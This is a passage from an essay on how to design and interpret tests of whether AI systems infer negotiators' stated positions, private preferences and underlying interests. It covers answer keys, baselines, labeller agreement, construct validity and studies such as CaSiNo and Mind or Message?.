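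People should still check a sample of the judge's decisions, including plenty of doubtful cases. If two people agree on only 75% of the doubtful ones, the tester can't put much weight on a difference of a few points between two systems.

### Reasons written to fit a ranking

People can also give reasons that played no part in forming the preference. In CaSiNo's campsite negotiations, players wrote reasons to fit randomly assigned priorities, drawing on their own experience of camping. Many of these reasons are convincing. One player said they needed extra firewood to keep warm because of their arthritis, and another said they needed water for going on runs. A player assigned water as the lowest priority explained, "We don't drink water that often."

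The arthritis may well be real, but firewood came first because that was the order on the player's card. If water had been first, the same person would have written about water. Chawla and colleagues chose food, water and firewood so that people could identify with any order they were given. That made sense for producing lively conversations, but it means that people could find a plausible reason for every possible ranking.

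Offering a substitute would show whether a player's interest is warmth or the bonus. If it were warmth, thick blankets would do nearly as well as firewood. But blankets earn nothing in the game, so a player who cared about the bonus would turn them down. Chawla and colleagues note that their design also leaves out deals like the one in the orange story, where each side takes a different part of the same item.

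These written reasons are still useful for testing whether a system can follow the arguments people make. A tester who uses them should call them stated reasons and not report the result as accuracy on interests.

The same thing can happen outside experiments. Perhaps Ana asked for Saturdays because the previous tenant had them, and thought of her customers only when the interviewer asked for a reason. She wouldn't be lying, since her customers do work on weekdays. Interviewing her before the meeting reduces the risk, because she won't yet have had to defend her demand to anyone. The interviewer can also look for evidence that existed before the question, such as an appointment book showing that many customers cancelled on weekdays.

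### Points that go by the name of interests

Some tests use the word "interests" for something else. In SoCRATES, AI agents play the parties to 40 disputes based on real ones, and an AI mediator tries to bring them to agreement. Each party has 100 points divided among the topics in dispute according to how much each matters to it. The paper defines these points as preferences, but the agents' prompt calls them "Your interests (100 pts total)".

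By the definitions used here, the paper is right and the prompt is wrong. In one scenario, a company wants to close a hospital that loses it between $120 million and $150 million a year, and a regulator wants people nearby to keep their access to emergency care. If the company put 40 of its points on emergency care, that would show how much the topic mattered to it, but not that it was trying to stop its losses. A mediator would need to know that to suggest another way of stopping them.

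The reasons in SoCRATES come from another prompt, which tells a language model to write what each party wants on each topic and why. An answer key of interests could start from these statements, whereas choosing the points because of their label would mean scoring private preferences.

The label doesn't undermine the main results in Yun and colleagues, who measure how much closer the parties come to agreement with a mediator than without one. But it could easily mislead a later researcher who used the same files to test whether models can infer interests. The simplest precaution is to check whether an entry in the data records how much a party wants something or why they want it.

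### People who speak for others

A representative brings at least two sets of interests to a meeting. Rahwan and colleagues give the example of a travel agent who steers a customer towards one airline because it pays a higher commission. They also note that some goals belong to a role. A company director is responsible for profits and staff well-being, whatever the director personally cares about. They left roles out of their formal dialogues because the social relations were too complicated to define.

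A tester can't leave delegates out if the meeting is full of them. Suppose a union delegate who faces re-election next month is demanding a shorter shift. Her members want to collect their children from school, and flexible hours would let them do so, but she would prefer a victory she can announce. If the tester asks her why she wants a shorter shift, she will probably give her members' reason and describe it accurately. If the tester then offers her flexible hours and she refuses, the refusal may reflect her own interest in being re-elected.

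The key should therefore have one entry for the members' interests and another for the delegate's own. The interviewer should put the substitute to some of the members, who would have to live with it. A system that reads only the transcript may have little evidence about the delegate's private ambitions, so the tester may decide not to score that entry. But a system that infers that the members want to collect their children should get credit only for being right about the members, not for understanding the delegate.

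### The interest a person avows and what would serve it

Ana recognizes that she has an interest in seeing customers who work on weekdays. Whether evening opening would serve that interest is a separate question. The sample key for the workshop meeting did not separate the two. It listed "evening opening" under interests because the test question asked for an issue on the agenda. A careful key lists them separately, since a system can be right about one and wrong about the other.

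It isn't obvious that the second question has a right answer. One reason to think it does is that the customers will either come in the evenings or they won't, and the tenants could open for a month and count them. Rahwan and colleagues hold that beliefs can be checked against the world, and they let one agent challenge another's claim that a step would help to achieve a goal. People also talk as though there were a fact to discover. After a busy month of evenings, Ana might say, "I was wrong to insist on Saturdays," which would hardly make sense if there had been no right answer.

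By contrast, Rahwan and colleagues argue that a goal can't be incorrect in the way a belief can. An agent may show that someone's goal is unachievable or useless, but a buyer who wants a green car because he likes green has made no mistake. What would serve Ana depends partly on goals of this kind. Evening opening might bring her more customers but take away the hour when she reads to her daughter, and there is no outside measure of how many customers that hour is worth. Even "seeing customers" is vague. If the evenings brought twenty people who only browsed and the Saturdays brought eight who bought something, it would be up to Ana to say which served her interest better.

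A trial month might not settle it either, because the experience could change what she wants. She might come to love the quiet evenings and stop caring how many people came. It is unclear whether the tester should then score against what she wanted before the trial or what she wants after it.

Each side seems right about a different question. A tester with evidence can put in the key whether Ana's weekday customers would come in the evenings, because that is a matter of fact. But whether Ana would be better off opening in the evenings depends on how she weighs one part of her life against another. An answer key shouldn't settle that for her, and a system that acted on its own answer could be accused of paternalism.

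The tester can put the avowed interest in one column and the factual claim in another, along with the evidence for it.

| Participant | Interest the participant confirmed | Arrangement that would serve it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Seeing customers who work on weekdays | Evening opening | Nine of her twelve regular customers say they would come |
| Ben | Keeping his monthly costs within what he can pay | Letting the spare bench to a fourth tenant | A signed offer that would cut his share by £70 |
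| Chloe | Knowing in advance what she will have to pay | A fixed rent for a year | The landlord's draft lease |

The two columns should have separate scores. A system that infers that Ana wants to see her weekday customers and suggests home visits has identified her interest, but its workable suggestion would require more of her than she would accept. A system that suggests evening opening because it infers that she likes to work at night has found the best arrangement but misread her reason, and it would go wrong if asked for an alternative. If nobody has asked the customers whether they would come, the tester should leave the third column blank and score only the interest.

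## Why a score that mixes the targets cannot be interpreted

A tester who has all three answer keys can mark the same answers against each one. Even in the workshop example, which is small enough to mark by hand, the score depends heavily on the key.

### Marking the three tenants

The simplest system to score is a repetition baseline, which answers every question with the participant's stated position. When the tester asks which issue matters most to each tenant, the baseline gives the Saturday slot for Ana, the noise limit for Ben and the rent share for Chloe. It has to follow the conversation, but it doesn't try to work out what anyone privately wants.

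Two imaginary systems are useful for comparison. A preference reader always correctly identifies the person's private preference, and an interest reader always correctly identifies the issue that would best serve the person's interest.

| System | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Positions | Private preferences | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition baseline | Saturday slot | Noise limit | Rent share | 3/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
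| Preference reader | Saturday slot | Rent share | Rent share | 2/3 | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Interest reader | Evening opening | Rent share | Rent share | 1/3 | 2/3 | 3/3 |

The baseline and the interest reader both score 2/3 on private preferences, but the baseline is wrong about Ben and the interest reader is wrong about Ana. Someone counting votes needs to know which of these mistakes to expect, and the score doesn't show that.

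If the tester doesn't say which key they used, the score is even less informative, because 2/3 appears four times in the table, at least once for every system.

### A hundred participants

Anyone can check the individual answers for three tenants, but most tests have far more participants, and readers see only the totals. Suppose a tester asks one question about each of 100 participants, every question has at least four possible answers, and the answer keys compare as follows.

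| How the keys compare | Participants | Example |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 50 | Chloe |
| Only the position differs | 20 | Ben |
| Only the interest differs | 20 | Ana |
| All three differ | 10 | A tenant who demands a noise limit, privately wants cheaper rent because money is short, and would gain more from evening opening |

The baseline is right about all 100 positions. It is right about the private preferences of the 70 people whose preference matches their position (the 50 like Chloe and the 20 like Ana). It is right about the interests of only the 50 people like Chloe. The other scores are counted the same way.

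| System | Positions | Private preferences | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition baseline | 100 | 70 | 50 |
| Preference reader | 70 | 100 | 70 |
| Interest reader | 50 | 70 | 100 |

These numbers are invented, but the method works for any group. If a system is perfect on one target, its score against another target's answer key is the percentage of participants for whom the two keys agree, so an excellent system can look poor. The preference reader correctly infers what all 100 people privately want, but a tester who marked it against positions would report 70% and might look for 30 errors to fix. If the developers then trained the system to correct those "errors", they would turn it into a repetition baseline.

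### When each label comes from a different key

Now suppose that nobody has chosen a target, and each participant's label comes at random from one of the three keys, with an equal chance of each. A system's expected score is then the average of its three separate scores:

- Repetition baseline: (100 + 70 + 50) / 3 = 73.3
- Preference reader: (70 + 100 + 70) / 3 = 80
- Interest reader: (50 + 70 + 100) / 3 = 73.3

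The baseline and the interest reader get the same score, although they give different answers for half the participants. The baseline reports only what people say they want, while the interest reader always infers an underlying interest. A buyer who saw only the scores would think the systems were interchangeable.

The preference reader's 80% is misleading too. It is the highest score any system could expect, but readers would assume that the system could still gain 20 points. A good system answers correctly for the 50 participants on whom all the keys agree. For the 40 on whom two keys agree, the best strategy is to give the answer those two share, which is right two times in three. For the remaining 10, no answer is right more than one time in three. The expected total is 50 + 26.7 + 3.3 = 80.

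These figures are averages over many possible labellings, and a real test has only one. The gap between the baseline and the interest reader has a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so either could easily finish six points ahead by chance. Their ranking also depends on the mix of labels. If 60% of the labels were positions and 20% came from each of the other keys, the expected scores would be 84 for the baseline, 76 for the preference reader and 64 for the interest reader. If 60% were interests instead, the expected scores would be 64 for the baseline and 84 for the interest reader.

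A lenient tester might accept any answer that matches at least one of the keys. All three systems would then score 100%.

### What a score on one key implies about another

Suppose a paper reports that a system scored 80% against positions, and a mediator wants to know how well it would score against private preferences. Let s be the reported score, t the score the mediator wants, and a the share of questions on which the two answer keys agree. The system is either right on both keys or wrong on both where they agree, and right on at most one where they differ.

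The lowest possible t occurs when a system earns as many of its marks as possible where the keys differ, because those marks don't carry over. They can contribute at most 1 − a to its score s, so t must be at least s + a − 1, or zero if that is negative.

The highest possible t depends on whether s or a is larger. If s is no larger than a, the system could have earned all its marks where the keys agree, and could match the other key everywhere the two differ. Its score on the other key would then be s + (1 − a). If s is larger than a, at least s − a of its marks came from questions where the keys differ, and on those it must be wrong on the other key, so t is at most 1 − (s − a). One formula covers both cases:

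max(0, s + a − 1) ≤ t ≤ 1 − |s − a|

If a system scores 80% against positions (s = 0.8) and the two keys agree on 70% of participants (a = 0.7), its score against private preferences (t) could be anywhere from 50% to 90%. Suppose two papers each test a system on 100 participants and report 80% against positions. The first system gives the right position for all 30 participants on whom the keys differ but is wrong about 20 of the other 70, so it scores 50% on private preferences. The second is right about all 70 participants on whom the keys agree. For the remaining 30, it gives the position for 10 and the private preference for 20, so it scores 90% on private preferences.

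If s + a is at least 1, the range of possible scores on the other key is 2(1 − s) or 2(1 − a) wide, whichever is smaller. A perfect score on one key therefore fixes the other score at a. If nobody has measured how often the two keys agree (a), a score of 80% against positions is compatible with any score on private preferences, from 0% to 100%. The formula also requires s to come from a single known key, so it doesn't apply to a score from a mixed key.

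### How keys get mixed

A vague question can have much the same effect as drawing labels at random from three keys, because each labeller has to decide what the question means. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied what happens when raters consider more than one answer reasonable but have to choose one. The raters' choices don't show that they also found another answer acceptable, and people and language models may choose differently.

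Researchers tested five commercial models as judges of whether online comments were toxic. Testers normally pick the judge that agrees most often with a single "correct" label for each comment. That judge performed up to 34% worse than the one chosen by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings per comment.

Guerdan and colleagues suggest letting raters select every answer they find reasonable. This would be a good way to try out a question about stakes. If a labeller ticked both "noise limit" and "rent share" for Ben, the tester would learn that the question was ambiguous and should then rewrite it, because accepting both answers would give full marks to systems that do opposite things. Asking "What did Ben ask for?" removes most of the ambiguity, whereas people may still disagree about whether a comment is toxic even after reading a careful definition.

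Measuring agreement between labellers doesn't reliably reveal that they are labelling different targets. Suppose three labellers read the 100 participants' conversations, two taking the question to be about positions and one about private preferences, and each is always right about their own target. The first two always agree, and each agrees with the third 70% of the time, so 80% of pairs match. If the labellers use four labels equally often, Fleiss's kappa is 0.73, which might well satisfy the tester. A majority vote would overrule the third labeller in all 30 disagreements, and the tester might drop her for carelessness. If two of the labellers for the next batch read the question her way, the second half of the answer key would record private preferences instead of positions.

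When each of the three labellers has a different target in mind, kappa falls to 0.51. This low agreement should worry the tester, who could easily blame it on difficult transcripts or poor labeller training.

A single label can also combine different facts. In the survey that Joseph and colleagues compared with tweets, people counted as against masks if they called masks ineffective, which is a belief, or said they didn't follow advice to wear them, which is behaviour. People counted as in favour if they said they followed the advice closely. Someone who thought masks were useless but wore one every day to keep a job would seem to fit both definitions. Joseph and colleagues chose sensible questions from an existing survey, and they acknowledge that other choices might have changed particular results. Still, a system scored against these labels could be right about what someone does while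 misjudging what they believe.

Researchers can also merge the keys by assuming that what the parties say is broadly truthful, as Konishi and colleagues do. Labels built this way will be positions for anyone who is bluffing.

Reusing data adds to the risk. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 tests of language models from leading conferences. About 78% of the papers defined what they were measuring, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions contested, meaning the term had many possible definitions or no clear one. About 43% of the tests reused data from earlier tests, and only a third took all their questions from one source. These percentages are approximate, because reviewers who assessed the same papers agreed only moderately.

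For the campsite negotiations, CaSiNo's files record the item rankings players were assigned, while NegotiationToM's record the rankings players stated. NegotiationToM's test question still refers to a player's "high preference for items", so a researcher who searched both datasets for "preference" could pool them without noticing that the word has two meanings.

If half the labels in a pooled key were positions and half were private preferences, the repetition baseline and the preference reader from the 100-participant example would each have an expected score of 85%. Each would score 100% on one half and 70%, the rate at which the two keys agree, on the other. Their expected scores would also be equal at any other rate of agreement.

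A system's actions may also be poor evidence of what it has inferred. *Distilling Bayesian Belief States into Language Models for Auditable Negotiation* describes a small model trained to report what it believed about the other player's priorities and then choose an action, such as accepting an offer. The paper examines 181 turns on which the model made a decision or an offer, or could have accepted one. The model did what a planning program would have recommended, given the model's belief, on 49 of the 116 turns when that belief was correct and 27 of the 65 when it was wrong, or about 42% in both cases. In a separate test, replacing the model's belief with a badly wrong one changed its action on only 1.8% of turns. A tester who scored this model's offers would learn very little about what it had inferred.

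### Two human scores on the campsite negotiations

Chan and colleagues report that people scored 91% on the preference order that CaSiNo players stated, while Chawla and colleagues report 75% on the order assigned to the players. The 16-point gap is hard to interpret because the two groups ran their tests differently.

| | Stated order | Assigned order |
|---|---|---|
| Human score | 91.14% | 75% |
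| Who answered | Three computer science students, by majority vote | One of the paper's authors |
| Answers the score covers | Those after every round | Those after five messages from the player |
| If an item's rank was unclear | "Not given" was an option | The reader had to guess |
| Where the key came from | Graduate students' labels | The order each player received |

Some of these differences probably make the gap look too large. A majority vote corrects one student's slip if the other two are right, while nobody corrected the author's slips. The "not given" option also makes some questions easy. In the first round, players often just greet each other and ask what the other needs, so a careful student can get full marks by answering "not given" three times. The students who answered may also have shared habits with the students who wrote the labels, such as treating a request for three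 packages of firewood as a sign that firewood is the player's top priority.

The stopping points probably have the opposite effect. The author also answered at earlier points in the conversations, but the 75% covers only her answers after five messages, when the players had revealed more. If her score had been averaged over every round, like the students', it would probably have been lower and the gap wider. Some of her 75% will also have come from lucky guesses.

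Suppose none of these differences existed, and the same answers had scored 91% on one key and 75% on the other. As a rough guide, the earlier formula shows that the keys would have to agree on between 66% and 84% of questions. People would then have stated their assigned order in roughly two-thirds to five-sixths of conversations.

Researchers could measure this directly, since the assigned orders of the NegotiationToM players are already recorded. The same readers could answer both questions about the same conversations, at the same point in each and with the same options.

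Chan and colleagues' three students identified the stated order correctly in every round of a conversation 75.44% of the time. One reader guessing the assigned order late in a conversation also scored about 75%. "People score 75% on CaSiNo dialogues" could therefore refer to either result.

### Construct validity

Social scientists have long dealt with the same problem. They can't observe intelligence or social class directly, so they measure something related, such as test answers or income. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) calls the thing researchers want to measure a construct and the way they measure it an operationalization. Construct validity is how meaningful and useful the results are as measurements of the construct.

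Jacobs and Wallach treat validity as a matter of degree. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their ideas to language models used as judges, also describes it as dependent on context. For example, an answer key made of positions is a good measure for checking the minutes of a meeting but a poor one for predicting how people will vote.

Some constructs have several competing meanings. Jacobs and Wallach think researchers must say which meaning they are using, but don't have to agree on one before measuring anything. Their main example is COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk that a US defendant will reoffend. Critics showed that it wrongly rated Black defendants as high risk more often than white defendants. The company behind it replied that a high-risk rating meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. The two sides were using different ideas of fairness, though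 they seemed to be arguing about statistics.

Researchers could easily have a similar argument about stake inference. One team might report 90% and another 75%, and they might argue about prompts and model sizes when one had measured positions and the other private preferences. This dispute would be easier to settle than the one about COMPAS, where a tool often can't satisfy both ideas of fairness at once and somebody has to decide which matters more. Researchers studying stake inference can report results for both what Ben said and what he privately wants, in separate columns.

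Jacobs and Wallach also describe several ways to check a measurement, and a mixed key would pass some of them. One is face validity, which means that the results look plausible. Every label in a mixed key is true of the participant in some sense, so a reviewer who checked a sample would probably find nothing wrong. Content validity is stricter, because the measurement has to capture the whole construct and nothing else. A key made of positions fails this test as a measure of private preferences, because it omits any preferences people kept to themselves.

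Convergent validity means that results agree with other measurements of the same construct, but such agreement can be falsely reassuring. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS scores would probably agree with those of other tools that also treat arrests as a measure of crime. Similarly, two tests whose answer keys both recorded positions might rank systems in the same order, but that would not be evidence that either test measured private preferences. Discriminant validity is more useful here, because checking it can show whether a test is accidentally measuring some other construct. If a repetition baseline does nearly as well as the best system on a test of private preferences, the test is probably measuring how well systems find people's demands in a transcript.

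A measurement should also be reliable, giving similar results when nothing relevant has changed. Jacobs and Wallach describe Tim Clifford, an experienced New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An answer key that mixes the targets could cause similar but smaller swings if new labellers read the question differently. But reliability isn't enough, because labellers could produce almost the same wrong key every year.

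Only 53% of the papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed offered evidence that their test measured what it was supposed to. They recommend testing the parts of a complex ability separately, but accept that a combined measure can help when no single one is adequate. A tester could do both by publishing the score on each key beside the average. Readers would then see that the baseline and the interest reader both average 73.3, but the baseline scored 100, 70 and 50 on the three keys, while the interest reader scored 50, 70 and 100.

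### If the keys usually agree

A tester might argue for scoring everything against positions, because they are easy to label and most people say roughly what they want, and want it for obvious reasons. If the answer keys for positions and private preferences agree for 95% of participants, a system that scores 80% on positions must score between 75% and 85% on private preferences. That may be good enough for a rough estimate of the system's average performance.

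Scoring every answer against people's stated positions doesn't show whether a system can infer anything. Suppose 95 people out of 100 state their private preferences sincerely and five conceal them. A baseline that repeats each person's stated position scores 95% on private preferences. A second system that recognizes four of the five concealed preferences, but wrongly suspects four of the sincere people, also scores 95%. On positions, however, the baseline scores 100% and the second system 92%, because it loses marks for the four concealers it identified as well as the four sincere people it misjudged. A tester who used positions for everything would choose the baseline, even if the purpose was to find people who conceal their preferences.

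The tester also has to know that the keys agree. The few direct comparisons between what readers infer and what people report about themselves give mixed results. In Joseph and colleagues' comparison, agreement ranged from about 70% to more than 90%, depending on the opinion. Agreement about emotions was lower. For Li and colleagues' social media posts, kappa between readers and authors ranged from 0 to 0.45, depending on the emotion. *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025) compared customers' reports of their own emotions during customer service conversations with labels from three outside readers, and Krippendorff's alpha averaged only 0.21. Customers sometimes reported annoyance where the readers saw only neutral messages.

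Emotions are probably harder to read than demands about rent, so these figures don't show how often the answer keys for a meeting would agree. But agreement in them varies with the subject, so a tester should measure it in the kind of conversation the system will face. People dividing up household chores may have little to hide, while people negotiating a pay rise have a strong reason to misstate the lowest offer they would take.

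Even when the answer keys agree for most people, the exceptions may have something in common. Jacobs and Wallach discuss models that US health systems use to choose patients for extra support. The support is meant for those with the greatest medical needs, but many of the models predict costs instead. Sicker people generally cost more to treat, but people with poor access to care cost less than equally sick people who can get it. In one such model, Obermeyer and colleagues found that only 18% of the patients selected were Black, and that Black and white patients with similar predicted costs differed in health.

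Using positions in place of private preferences could do the same kind of harm. People with little bargaining power, like Ben, have good reason to keep quiet about what they want. Suppose positions and preferences differ for five people in a hundred, and those five are struggling to pay. A system that answers with everyone's position could score 95% on private preferences and be wrong about all five.

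## Testing which target a system tracks, and reporting the result

A system can score well on private preferences just by repeating stated positions, because most people say what they want. The quickest way to check for this is to run the repetition baseline on the same questions and score it against the same key of private preferences. For the baseline's answers, the tester copies each person's position from the key of positions. Where that key has "not stated", the baseline follows a rule chosen in advance, such as naming the issue the group discussed longest.

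This check is useless when the target is the position, because the baseline automatically gets every stated position right. When the target is private preferences, a baseline score close to 100% means hardly anyone in the test concealed anything. The tester then needs conversations in which people have more to hide.

It helps to compare the system with the baseline person by person. If the system judges 78 of 100 people correctly and the baseline judges 70 correctly, the system may have gained eight people the baseline got wrong and otherwise matched it. If the two were equally accurate, a result that one-sided would occur less than 1% of the time. But the system may instead have gained 14 people and lost six whom the baseline got right. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 12% of the time, and a mediator would also want to know about the six people lost.

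A score equal to the baseline, or a little lower, is harder to interpret. The system may be repeating people's positions and occasionally misreading them, or it may be inferring private preferences with moderate success.

### Questions on which the keys differ

The tester can tell these apart by looking at divergent items, which are questions where two answer keys give different answers. In the workshop, position and preference differ for Ben, and preference and interest differ for Ana.

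In the 100-participant test, the repetition baseline and the interest reader both scored 70 on private preferences. Suppose the tester adds a noisy preference reader, which tries to infer what each person privately wants and has a 70% chance of being right about any given person. All three systems then have the same total, but each is right about a different set of people.

| System | All 100 people | 30 whose position and preference differ | 30 whose preference and interest differ | 50 for whom all keys agree |
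|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition baseline | 70 | 0 | 20 | 50 |
| Interest reader | 70 | 20 | 0 | 50 |
| Noisy preference reader | about 70 | about 21 | about 21 | about 35 |

The columns add up to more than 100 people because the ten people for whom all three keys differ belong to both groups of 30.

The tester needs people whose position and preference differ, and also people whose preference and interest differ. In the first group, the interest reader gets 20 right and the noisy preference reader about 21, which is no real difference. Only results from the second group show that the interest reader is tracking interests instead of preferences.

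A tester can also help identify which target a system tracks by counting how many of its wrong answers match each of the other keys. All 30 of the baseline's wrong answers are the person's position, and all of the interest reader's are the issue that would serve the person best. The noisy reader's wrong answers follow no such pattern, and about half of them concern people like Chloe, about whom the other two systems are never wrong.

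A good score on divergent items is not enough, because a system could earn some of it by always rejecting the stated position. If each question has four possible answers, a system that picks at random from the three that are not the stated position will be right, on average, about ten of the 30 people whose position and preference differ. That beats the baseline's zero, but the system will be wrong about all 70 people who were sincere. The tester should publish the scores on both groups.

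Thirty items are also too few for a precise score. A system that gets 21 of them right could have a true accuracy from about 52% to 83%. Narrowing that range to ten points either way takes about 80 divergent items. If position and preference differ for 30% of people, the tester needs roughly 270 participants, and if they differ for only 5%, about 1,600. Role-plays in which the players have a reason to bluff need fewer participants. But concealment will be more common in them than in ordinary meetings, so the tester shouldn't average these items with the rest.

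Some people hide a preference so well that the transcript contains no trace of it, and even an ideal reader would get it wrong. To find these items, the tester can ask a few readers who know the right answer to mark every passage that points to it. Other readers, who don't know the answer, then see only those passages and choose among the four issues. If they do no better than guessing, the item is unanswerable. The tester should report how many items are unanswerable but keep them in the main score, since such people will also turn up when the system is in use.

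When the target is interests, the substitution test can supply the divergent items, because it records which alternatives each person accepted and refused.

### Changing something other than the transcript

Divergent items show which key a system's answers match, but not how it arrived at them. It might answer "rent share" for Ben because it assumes everyone worries about rent, or because it is assisting Chloe and has attributed her priorities to him. The next check is to keep the transcript identical, change one thing outside it that has no bearing on the correct answer, and see whether the system's answer changes.

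*Mind or Message?* does this on a large scale. The researchers wrote 40 scenarios, each about a job offer or a supplier's contract, in which two AI agents had to settle five issues with five possible outcomes each. Each agent had a private table that divided 100 points among the issues, and their top priorities always differed. Two issues mattered more to one agent than to the other, so the agents could trade them. The agents had opposite and equally strong wishes on a third, wanted the same outcome on a fourth, and cared little about the last.

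The agents negotiated each scenario four times, for a total of 160 negotiations. The researchers swapped which of two model families played which side, and either told the agents to describe their priorities truthfully or let them misrepresent those priorities. They then asked a language model 2,880 questions, or probes, nine for each agent in each negotiation. For each probe, the model saw the list of issues, a private table of points and the full transcript.

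Answering as one of the negotiators, the model named the partner's top priority correctly 51.2% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Its stated confidence was only slightly higher when it was right. Across the probes about partners' priorities, confidence averaged 0.537 when it had the top priority right and 0.520 when it had it wrong. A baseline that repeats each partner's stated top priority would have made the 51.2% easier to judge. If that baseline had scored 60%, for example, the model would have been more accurate had it simply repeated what partners said.

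To find out whether the model's own stake affected its answers, the researchers had it answer as an outside analyst with an interest in deals of this kind. They didn't change the negotiator's own points because it might have noticed that its earlier offers no longer made sense. In one version the analyst's table matched the partner's, and in another it was the inverse. The partner was the same in both, so the answers should have been the same, but the model named the partner's top priority correctly 66.6% of the time with the matching table and 51.6% with the inverted one.

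A rough calculation suggests how often the model relied on its own table. Suppose it sometimes ignored the transcript and named its own top priority, and otherwise judged from the transcript equally well in both versions. Its own top priority is always right when the tables match and always wrong when they are opposites, so the 15-point gap would mean that it ignored the transcript in about 15% of its answers. It would have been right on about 61% of the rest.

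The researchers therefore warn that if the people in a test mostly want the same things as the system's user, a system that attributes the user's priorities to everyone will look perceptive. They recommend reporting accuracy separately for pairs with similar preferences and pairs with opposed ones. In the workshop, a tester could ask about Ben three times, telling the system that it is assisting Ana, then Chloe, then nobody. If it answers "rent share" mainly when it is assisting Chloe, who also ranks the rent first, it has probably learned little about Ben.

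### People who assume opposed interests

People make a similar mistake. Thompson and Hastie (1990), in *Social perception in negotiation*, found that most negotiators begin by expecting the other side's interests to be completely opposed to their own. In the experiment, which Drake (1995) describes in *To Err Is Human*, 180 people played buyers and sellers of a car and had to agree on financing, delivery date, colour and tax rate. Financing and delivery were worth more to one side, and colour and tax to the other, so both could gain by trading concessions.

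Thompson and Hastie asked the players to estimate each other's payoffs at the start, after five minutes and at the end. According to Drake, nearly all of them made the "fixed-sum error", assuming that the other side had the same priorities and that every gain for one side was a loss for the other. For example, a seller who could earn between nothing and $4,000 on the financing would guess that the buyer's payoffs ran from $4,000 down to nothing.

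Pietroni, Van Kleef and colleagues (2008), in *Emotions as Strategic Information*, explain that negotiators often lack information about the other side's priorities and assume they match their own. Someone who makes this error will name their own top priority as the other side's, as the model seems to have done in some of its answers.

The "nearly all" figure for people isn't directly comparable with the model's 15%, because people gave their initial estimates before they had heard anything, while the model had read a whole negotiation. People also improve as they negotiate. Thompson and Hastie found that most of the learning happened within the first few minutes, and that early learners earned more than late ones. Their companion paper, *Judgment tasks and biases in negotiation*, reports that the fixed-pie assumption also appeared when negotiators thought aloud, and that many of them became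 less biased as they talked. The assumption may be weaker in larger meetings like the workshop's. *Multiparty Negotiations and the Fixed Pie Perception* (Montgomery, 2020) reports research in which negotiating in a group of more than two broke the assumption and led people to cooperate more.

People can also believe they disagree about an issue when both sides want the same outcome. Bazerman (2003), in *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson in which both sides wanted the same outcome on two of the eight issues. In 39% of pairs, the negotiators failed to agree on that outcome for at least one of the two. Thompson and Hrebec (1996), in *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making*, reviewed 32 experiments and found that such agreements were widespread.

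The AI agents in *Mind or Message?* had only one issue on which both sides preferred the same outcome, and 76.6% of their deals missed that outcome. The researchers compare this with the human error, but it may have a different cause. Deals picked at random from those acceptable to both sides would miss the outcome about 75% of the time, so the agents may have overlooked the issue without assuming that they disagreed about it.

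Thompson and Hastie found that the two human errors seemed unrelated, and the model's results fit that. Changing its table from matching to inverted changed its accuracy on the partner's top priority by 15 points, but it recognized the issue both sides agreed on about equally often with either table (34.1% and 35.3% of the time). A tester who measures only one of these errors could easily miss the other.

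Having a stake also affects how accurately people judge a negotiation they only watch. In *They saw a negotiation*, neutral observers were more likely than the negotiators to notice compatible interests. High involvement made observers who took a side less accurate, but it made neutral observers more accurate. The analyst in *Mind or Message?* always had a stake of some kind, so a tester who wants to know how a neutral system would perform should add a version of the test with no table of points.

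### Tone, status and evidence

The researchers also rewrote the partner's messages in a more assertive or more accommodating tone without changing the offers. The model named the top priority correctly 52.5% of the time with the assertive wording and 47.2% with the accommodating wording. Describing the partner as senior or junior did not change the model's accuracy, although the model estimated that a senior partner would hold out for about one point more.

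Before counting a change of answer as a mistake, the tester has to be sure that what they changed was irrelevant. Tone, for example, is sometimes evidence of a speaker's priorities. Pietroni and colleagues had 98 students sell computers to a simulated buyer. The hard disk was worth up to 33 points to the students and the monitor up to 17. The students became less likely to assume that the buyer shared their priorities when the buyer was angry about the monitor offers and happy about the hard disk offers, and more likely to assume it when the buyer was angry about the hard disk offers instead. The students reasonably concluded that people get angry about what matters to them.

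Making one complaint angrier might change someone's ranking, though making every message equally assertive shouldn't. *Mind or Message?* checked that the numbers in the rewritten messages stayed the same, but the new wording could still have strengthened some remarks more than others, which may explain part of the five-point difference.

A system that ignored the transcript would pass all these checks, because its answer would never change. The tester should therefore also make a change that ought to matter. For example, the tester could script two versions of a role-play in which Ben says that noise comes first for him. In one version he gives up the noise limit as soon as Chloe offers him a lower rent, and in the other he refuses the same trade. A system that tracks positions will answer "noise limit" both times. A system that tracks private preferences should answer "rent share" when he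 takes the trade and "noise limit" when he refuses it.

### Does the model understand messages better than minds?

The remaining probes in *Mind or Message?* asked each agent what its partner believed the agent's top priority was. The answers matched the partner's reported belief 72.5% of the time, although that belief was correct only 51.2% of the time. The researchers conclude that the agents follow the conversation far better than they understand the preferences behind it.

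Some of the 72.5% may be the model agreeing with itself, because one model answered every probe. The "partner" whose belief it predicted was the same model, reading the same transcript from the other side. Someone who forms an impression of Ben from a transcript and then has to guess another reader's impression will probably guess something close to their own. If that other reader is also them, they will usually be right, however little they understand other people. The researchers acknowledge that all their results about inference come from one reader, and they suggest repeating the work with a second. If a different model supplied the partners' beliefs and the match fell sharply, self-agreement would be the likely explanation.

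The model may also have answered as if the partner could see what the agent really wanted. Its answers matched the agent's true top priority 68.8% of the time, and the difference from 72.5% could easily be due to chance.

The paper also says that the model remained accurate about the partner's belief when that belief was wrong, which its percentages allow us to check roughly. Out of 320 answers, 232 matched the partner's reported belief. That belief was correct in 164 cases, so at least 68 of the matches must come from the 156 cases in which it was mistaken. The upper limit is 84, because 220 of the 320 answers named the agent's true top priority. The model therefore predicted a mistaken belief between 44% and 54% of the time, which is well above guessing but far below its overall match rate of 72.5%.

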